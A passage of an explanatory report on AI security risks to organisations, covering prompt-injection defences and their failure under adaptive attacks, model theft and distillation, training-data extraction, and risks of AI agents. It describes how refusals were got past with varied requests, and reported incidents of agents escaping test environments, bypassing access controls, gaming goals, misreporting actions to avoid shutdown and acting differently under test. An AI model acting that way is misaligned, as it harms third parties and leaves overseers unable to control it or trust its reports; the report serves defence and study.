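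This was an easy case, because the program could search for a secret it had been given. Confidential details that nobody had listed in advance, or that the model had paraphrased, would be harder to detect. Microsoft's link filter was also ordinary software that checked answers, and it failed because its rules were incomplete. But engineers can find and permanently fix such gaps, whereas they cannot block every way of phrasing an instruction.

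CaMeL also has limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones would block legitimate tasks, such as replying to an address given in a letter. Checks on actions also do not protect the content of a summary. If a letter causes the model to leave out an awkward fact, the assistant sends a misleading summary to the correct recipients. The architectural approach therefore stops many harmful actions, but it does not make the model's answers trustworthy.

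### How often defences fail

Defences against manipulated inputs fail much more often in tests when the attacker can adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

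Two of the 12 defences try to separate instructions from data more clearly. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell them apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The attacks' success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks, but rose above 95% against both defences when the attacks adapted. David C recommends marking data to make attacks harder, and the agent guide advises developers to give instructions a clear order of priority. Given these results, neither measure is likely to delay a determined attacker for long.

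The results of the largest public test look more encouraging at first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

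Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, the rates also include every failed experiment, which lowers them. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and about 13% of the submitted attempts succeeded.

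A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring if the attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a different Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 99% of the time within 100 attempts. The observed 63% suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others.

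Newer models do better on such tests. Anthropic publishes detailed results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks from a fixed Gray Swan collection succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For most other companies' models, the 15-attempt rate was between 24% and 53%.

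The same document gives results for an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Some runs included probes, which inspect what a model retrieves and flag apparent instructions.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Scenarios broken with probes on |
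|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 | 11 |

Fable 5.1 has the best result of the three against the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker broke more scenarios with it than with Opus 5. The fixed collection covers tasks other than coding, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but this doesn't explain the gap, because on coding alone the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. An insurer that chose a model by the fixed test could choose the one that is easier for a persistent attacker to break.

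Attack success rates also change when testers update their attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The rate was 4.8% on the larger collection of attacks used in September.

How often attacks succeed also depends on where the model is used. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

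In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 against prompt injection in 129 web browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts succeeded, but none did with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which combined probes with a program that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

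Both can be true, since zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with attackers succeeding in about 2% of similar ones. Anthropic also said in September that its browser attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused on newer models. If that was already the case in July, nobody had tailored the attacks to the safeguards that stopped them. Nasr and colleagues used tailored attacks to break defences that had also looked nearly perfect.

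## Theft of models and extraction of training data

Some attackers want to take something from an AI system rather than change how it behaves. "Model theft" is a loose term for several different losses, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. There are four to keep apart:

- **Copying the weights**, by breaking in or with an insider's help. The thief gets the model itself and can run it, retrain it or strip out its safety training unobserved. NSA and its partners give the fullest advice on this, in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*.
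- **Imitating the model**, by training another one on its answers. The imitator gets an approximation of some of its abilities but never holds the weights. ASD's ACSC and its partners call this model stealing in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*.
- **Recovering training data** from the model's answers. The attacker gets passages of text, or facts about the people in the data. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* has an example, and *AI Data Security* recommends some defences.
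- **Giving confidential material to an outside AI service.** An employee does this voluntarily, and the provider then holds a copy. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* covers this too.

### Protecting the weights

A model can be small compared with the effort of making it. One with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* contains five main protections:

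| Protection | Attack it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person control: nobody can open the weights alone | A dishonest employee, or an outsider with one stolen login, copies the file | Two people who work together |
| Encryption, with the key in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for keys) | A thief takes a disk or a backup | An intruder on the running server, which normally has to decrypt the weights to use them |
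| Storage in a separate, highly restricted zone | An intruder on the office network moves on to the weights | Anyone with permission to enter the zone |
| API responses with only the data the task needs | An attacker uses extra details, such as confidence scores, to work out what is inside the model | The answer itself |
| Disabling hardware connections that the system doesn't need | Someone copies the weights over a forgotten wireless link | The connections that the system does need |

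NSA and its partners also advise protecting against side channels, which are signals such as power use or radio emissions that can reveal what a computer is processing.

None of the five measures stops a competitor from imitating the insurer's quoting model through normal paid access. Four of them restrict access to the weights, which the competitor doesn't need. The fifth, minimal API responses, helps a little, because a bare price gives the competitor less information than a price with an itemised explanation. But the insurer has to give customers the price, which is what the competitor wants to predict.

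NSA and its partners advise organisations to monitor for attempts to "aggregate inference responses", meaning to collect many of a model's answers. This is the guide's closest measure against imitation of the model. It might reveal an imitator, but only after the imitator has some of the answers.

### RAND's five security levels

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* has a single list of protections for everyone and leaves each organisation to decide how far to go. RAND, a US research institute, started instead from who might attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should usually stop:

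| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state institutions, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same institutions, when the theft is a top priority for them |

RAND researchers identified 38 ways to attack model weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, groups them into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials.

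The insurer's likely thieves are a competitor or a departing employee, so level 3 would probably be enough for its quoting model. A company that develops frontier models has to expect foreign intelligence services to target it. Two-person control and isolated storage would help either company, but an organisation could adopt everything on NSA's list without knowing which level it had reached.

In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is meant to withstand attacks by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Even the best current practice at frontier AI companies falls short of level 5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an Institute for Security and Technology page about the project, which Thiergart co-leads. The task force expects AI to be automating AI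 research before any company reaches that level.

### Insiders and what they can take

Insiders may already have access that outsiders would have to steal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China.

An insider can also do harm without copying the weights. If an employee secretly recorded a meeting about how the company trains its models, the five protections would make no difference, because they only guard a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the loss of know-how that makes AI systems better, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. The paper identifies 44 ways to attack this know-how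 and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

Unauthorized use of a model differs from copying it because a company can shut off access once it finds out, but cannot recall a copied file. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders gained use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then on limited release, through a contractor's access.

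### Imitating the insurer's model

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the theft of the insurer's model in only two sentences. In practice, it could work like this:

1. The competitor invents thousands of customers of different ages, with different cars and addresses.
2. It requests a quote for each and records the price.
3. It trains its own model to predict the price from the customer's details.
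4. It tests the copy on new invented customers and requests more quotes wherever the copy is furthest off.

MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the same basic method. The attacker trains a new model using the target model's answers as labels.

The competitor doesn't need a quote for every possible customer. If the price depended on five details with ten possible values each, there would be 100,000 combinations, but a surcharge for young drivers would show up after a few hundred quotes. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of such attacks as low to moderate. They are relatively easy if the owner has no access controls or query limits, and harder if the model's outputs are complex.

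The competitor gets the insurer's prices but not the claims records behind them. It can't tell which prices are mistakes, and its copy goes out of date when the insurer retrains its model. RAND points out that an attacker can also search a copy for weaknesses before attacking the original. Someone who wanted to get retouched photographs past the insurer's damage-assessment model could practise on a copy, and the insurer would see none of the failed attempts.

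### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make versions that cost less to run. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 university project. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

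Distillation uses much the same method as in the insurer example, and Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, treats distillation attacks and model extraction as the same thing. But the insurer's competitor wants to replicate a single narrow function, while a distiller usually has a capable model already and wants to add particular skills to it, such as programming. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

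Each answer is also more useful to a distiller. A quote is one number, while a language model can write out a chain of reasoning for the student model to learn from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind completed answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to extract their models' abilities that month.

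That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made a broader accusation in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. No agency from another Five Eyes country signed the advisory.

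NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that gained access to models without breaking into a server. They connected through cloud providers and resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and used a grey market of "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, and dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out the following month. DeepSeek could have used these two to train later versions of its models, but not in the period stated.

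The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, rather than a supplement to it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The volume of traffic doesn't show how important distillation was, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can be useful, as the Shanghai project shows. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were a small share of the total Anthropic counted.

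Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the clearest breach is of the American companies' terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. US officials have also warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

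Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, a spokesperson said that American companies also distil models, including Chinese ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

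The officials are right that distillation is a legitimate technique, as Anthropic and the three US agencies also say. But the officials don't address the fraudulent accounts or the breach of terms. The comparison with American companies is also weak where a Chinese developer has published its model under a licence that allows distillation, because no one has broken any terms.

### Defences against distillation

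The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend that companies share information with cloud providers and resellers, which could help against a campaign spread over several services.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could harm honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake. The agencies report that distillers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. The insurer could hardly use this defence, since it would mean deliberately quoting some people the wrong price.

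### Getting training data out of a model

An attacker can also use a model's outputs to learn about its training data. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce passages it was trained on. In model inversion, the attacker uses the outputs to estimate features of the training data, for instance by reconstructing a face from a face-recognition system. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be sensitive in itself. If an insurer trained a model only on customers it suspected of fraud, a record's presence would reveal the suspicion.

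The case study in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* is a 2023 experiment on ChatGPT by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then produced other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied from its training data.

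OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of text from public datasets. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or roughly 37 words, were identical. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. The model produced training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

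Those figures are probably too low. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, while the automatic comparison had found only 70. However, anything they could confirm this way was already public. The trick also failed on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

Attackers can't look up a company's private training records online, but this gives the company little protection, because Nasr and colleagues found another way to tell real training data from invented text. They compared how predictable a passage was to the model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage was very likely memorised if it was much more predictable to the model than its compressibility would suggest.

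Later research shows that the problem persisted after GPT-3.5. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it exactly. If a model did so, they kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers varied the request with random misspellings and other changes until a version worked. The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel, counting only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

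| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model and did not present the figures as a ranking. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. They tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

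*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, which can easily arise by chance. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, often with exact phrases from the book.

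Cooper, who helped write both the ChatGPT study and the one on *Harry Potter*, accepts that models memorise text. Cooper also accepts that the longest passages in the disputed paper, some of them hundreds of words, are real extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can bring out a great deal of memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes running the same test on similar text that the model has never seen, to find out how often the model "reproduces" that text. This check would help with such disputes.

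All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages can't be applied to models from late 2026. They are also a poor guide to how likely the insurer's model is to repeat one customer's phone call, because a famous novel probably appears in training data many times, in full and in quotations, while the call may appear only once.

The safest defence is to keep sensitive details out of the training data, because a model can't reveal a policyholder's real name, for example, if it wasn't trained on that name. In *AI Data Security*, NSA and its partners suggest masking, which replaces such details with realistic but false ones.

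They also suggest **differential privacy**, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In its standard form, the developer chooses a number called the privacy budget, ε. If two datasets differ in one person's record, the probability of any given result can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether the person was included. With ε = 5, it is about 148, a much weaker guarantee. A smaller budget requires more random noise, which makes the model less accurate. NSA and its partners mention this trade-off but don't recommend a budget.

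### Confidential material from staff

An organisation can lose confidential data to an AI service without being attacked. For example, an employee of the insurer might paste 200 claims letters into a public chatbot to summarise them. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that the provider may add such material to its training data, where it could influence answers to people outside the organisation.

The more immediate risk is probably the copy on the provider's servers. An intruder there could read all 200 letters, while someone questioning a later model could extract only what it had memorised. A promise not to train on customers' data removes only the risk of extraction from a model.

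ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to find out whether a service retrains on what customers enter, in which countries it processes the data, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. They recommend considering a private version of the service if one exists. They also want staff to know what they may enter and to get approval before entering sensitive information.

An organisation can answer these questions only if it knows which service its staff use. An employee who finds a cheap reseller of Claude or GPT may be sending the letters through the same kind of proxy that distillers use. Anthropic reports that these proxy networks mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A proxy's operator can usually read whatever passes through it, and the insurer would have no contract with that operator.

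## Excess privilege and unintended behaviour in AI agents

Until now, the insurer's language model has mostly produced text for people to read. An AI agent also acts through other software, with little human intervention. The guide by ASD's ACSC and its partners, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, tools, outside data, a memory and a way of planning. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

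The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it carries out any requests in that text, such as opening a customer's file or making a payment, and adds the results to the model's next prompt. This repeats until the task is finished.

Suppose a customer claims £1,800 for a dented door and the model misreads the figure as £18,000. A claims handler may notice the mistake if the model is only writing a summary, but if it is part of an agent with access to the payment system, the insurer pays £18,000. Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task would contain at least one error about 18% of the time.

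The three central documents of 2024 and 2025 offer little guidance on excess privilege and unintended behaviour in AI agents. In *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, ASD's ACSC tells staff to check AI-generated results carefully before using them, but an agent acts on its results at once unless someone has built in a pause. NCSC New Zealand (2024) described the aims of *Deploying AI Systems Securely* as protecting AI systems' confidentiality and integrity and dealing with known vulnerabilities. The three risk areas of *AI Data Security* all concern what goes into a model rather than what it may do to other systems. The December 2025 principles on operational technology are more relevant because they call for human oversight and ways to fail safely, but they are about physical equipment.

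### Five groups of risk

In the May 2026 guide, the agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

| Group | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | Poor choices during set-up leave a way in | A customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed |
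| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its developers did not foresee, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent makes something up and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment that turns out to be wrong, and each one's log shows only part of the decision |

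The groups overlap. The customer-support example is also a structural failure, because the organisation had not properly separated the agents that handle billing and refunds, and the attacker goes on to reach them.

Structural risks also include the way agents choose tools. The agencies warn that agents more often choose tools whose written descriptions are persuasive. An attacker could therefore publish a malicious tool with a persuasive description, or give it nearly the same name as a legitimate one.

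Accountability is harder than with ordinary software because an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, so investigators can't count on reproducing a fault by repeating the request. The agencies recommend detailed logs but warn that these can be huge and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

### The procurement agent

In the agencies' most useful scenario, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers, and an attacker ends up changing contracts and approving payments. A table matches each step with controls from elsewhere in the guide.

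| What happens | What would break the chain | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews this only at deployment | Minimum access, with permissions that expire when a job is done | The agent still has to be able to pay suppliers |
| Other agents come to trust whatever it sends | A fresh check of every request, whichever agent sent it | A false request in the correct form may pass |
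| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses | An approved list of tools, and checks on what they send back | Someone may compromise an approved tool between checks |
| Through the tool, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments | A check on who is really asking, and a person's approval for large payments | A busy approver may accept a plausible request |
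| The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, so nobody notices for some time | Records of which tool and request led to each action, stored where the agent can't alter them | The money may already be gone |

The fourth step makes the agent a confused deputy, tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Suppose the compromised tool only converts currencies and has no permission to change contracts. An attacker who controlled the tool alone could do little beyond falsifying exchange rates. But when the agent asks to change a contract, the contract system allows it because it checks only the agent's permissions, not those of the request's source.

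The remedy is to check each action against the authority of whoever originally asked for it. As with prompt injection, the software around the model has to do this check.

The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys, and a register of the agents allowed to connect. If ten agents shared one key, a thief could use it to pose as any of them, and cancelling it would stop all ten. Separate identities limit the damage from a stolen key, but they don't prevent a confused deputy, because the request to change the contract comes from the procurement agent itself. The agencies also recommend having agents prove that they are running unmodified code, but this wouldn't help if the attacker had changed only what the agent read.

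### When the system itself is the source

Nearly all the threats in the earlier documents require an attacker. Hallucination and data drift can occur without one, but they make a system's output wrong rather than lead it to bypass a security control. The behaviour group in the May 2026 guide adds the risk that an agent will break rules while carrying out a task its own operator gave it.

The agencies' main scenario for this group of risks is a poor example because the problem starts with a malicious insider. The insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which makes this another case of a confused deputy.

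The better example is an agent that turns off security updates to increase uptime. The operator wanted a reliable server and measured reliability by uptime, so the agent achieved the goal as written but defeated its purpose by making the server less safe. Researchers call this specification gaming.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, altered the gym's booking system to reserve places further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not explicitly approved either change.

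Neither the gym nor the other customer had chosen to use the agent, but both suffered the consequences. Advice to people who adopt agents can't fully protect others who encounter them, so ASD told online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users properly. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes the first publication by Australia's AI Safety Institute, a study of the related risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact.

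The agencies also warn of deception, such as an agent misreporting its actions in a way that avoids shutdown or concealing a vulnerability it has found. They describe some of these actions as ones people "would interpret as" deceptive, which leaves open whether the agent intends to deceive. A false report matters for an organisation's security either way. The agencies name no system or study in support, so readers can't judge from the guide how common such behaviour is.

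Agents may also act differently when they are being tested. The insurer might test a claims agent on 500 old claims and find no fault, then see it take shortcuts with real customers because it had detected signs of the test. This resembles a backdoor, but no attacker planted it, and it is triggered by the absence of a test.

This weakens much of the agencies' other advice, which relies heavily on testing. They suggest varying the timing and conditions of tests, using several independent monitoring systems, and comparing what an agent reports with what it did. These measures make tests harder for an agent to detect, but can't establish that a test went undetected. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

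### Agents that left their test environments

Three organisations that test advanced models disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026. In the first, OpenAI gave a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the incident unfolded as follows:

1. The models went beyond their intended test environment to obtain the benchmark's solution.
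2. They connected to the internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software that OpenAI was running.
3. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

In this OpenAI test, the models engaged in specification gaming that had real victims. The test was meant to measure how well the models could solve the problems, but they could also score by finding the answers. ASD stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in its products, so the test did not reflect normal use.

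According to a commentary by Sibenco, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The models had internet access that Anthropic had not meant to give them. Checking the network settings before the test might have prevented this, but OpenAI's case calls for a different precaution because its models got past an existing barrier.

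The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents access to the open internet to test their hacking abilities. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. Its investigation found that some agents had kept up activity outside the test's scope, including unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

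All three of these incidents occurred in tests of hacking, where such behaviour might be expected, but a fourth occurred during a research task. On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model got around access blocks on a Medicare statistics service, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

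OpenAI said that it had not authorised these actions, that the model lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and that it had found no evidence of access to medical records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". The harm therefore appears to have been small. The case shows that an agent may bypass access controls even when its task is unrelated to hacking, but not how often products with full safeguards do so.

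OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox. Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, reports that the prime minister's office knew by 15 September and that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the statistics service, informed ASD's ACSC that day. The day before, ASD's head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a summit that Australia lacked a formal early warning system for AI threats, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). In November, the government accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour, but this has not yet created a duty to report.

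"Misaligned" here means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for a system. *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, an alert issued by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) in September 2026, gives advice on reducing the risk and using AI securely. Cyber agencies normally issue alerts about attackers and software flaws. By using the same format for misalignment, ASD made it a matter for an organisation's security team as well as the companies that train models.

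On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, advice for organisations that test agents' hacking abilities or prepare them for defensive work. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain an agent, and recommends limited permissions, login credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. These measures would address several weaknesses behind the summer's incidents, but the advice does not cover agents in everyday use.

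### Controls in the harness

An agent's harness is the software around its model. It controls what the model receives, which tools are available and what happens to each request. ASD's ACSC wrote in July 2026 that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that one built around mid-range models can match the best models at finding and fixing software flaws. Microsoft's harness for this work, MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents.

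That update was mainly about hacking and defence, but it also matters to organisations choosing an agent. A safety test of a model covers only the harness used in the test. If the insurer moves the same model to a harness with more tools, it has a different agent and should test again. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces separate guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

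Controls against prompt injection that sit outside the model belong in the harness, where they also help against other faults. The insurer's harness could refuse any payment above £500 or to an account that isn't in the customer's file. Such a rule works equally well against a dishonest letter, a misread figure and an agent taking a shortcut. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD has urged organisations to adopt harness controls.

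A harness is software and can have flaws of its own. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment partly through a previously unknown flaw, so a capable agent may find a gap that its operator missed.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Because testing has limits, an organisation may not be able to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave, but it can still limit how much it stands to lose. If the insurer's agent only sorts incoming letters by subject, an ordinary mistake would at worst delay a letter. The same agent with access to payments could lose money that the insurer never gets back.

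One objection to the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is that organisations have already gone much further. The agencies open the same guide by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". They also recommend that high-stakes actions be approved by a person and by several agents, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. They evidently expect many readers not to follow the advice, and a guide that covered only low-risk uses would leave those readers without help.

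The name of a task also doesn't show how much harm an agent can do while performing it. Most people would call booking a gym class or looking up public spending low-risk, yet ASD responded to the gym case by telling individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent's access, including to other people's systems, matters more than its task. The advice against broad access is therefore the more important half, and choosing low-risk tasks is a weak safeguard without it.

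The objection is strongest for cyber defence, which is sensitive by nature. In its July 2026 statement on the OpenAI test, the Australian Signals Directorate called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and privileges as their confidence grows. The May guide's introduction reads as though agents should always be limited to low-risk work, but its conclusion is closer to the July advice, recommending gradual deployment that begins with low-risk tasks.

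The Information Security Manual (ISM), the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) catalogue of recommended security controls, has moved in the same direction. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes how the manual progressed from securing AI applications to using AI for defence in its June 2026 edition. ASD's later *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that AI applications require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, whereas previously each organisation decided which actions were risky enough to flag. The new wording is stricter about approval but presupposes that AI applications will be involved in sensitive work.

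A defensive agent is also an unusually attractive target. It has to read material that attackers wrote, such as phishing emails and malware, and it needs wide access to be useful. In guidance on AI for defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says AI can open new routes for attack through excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without adequate safeguards. An agent that responds to intrusions could easily combine all three.

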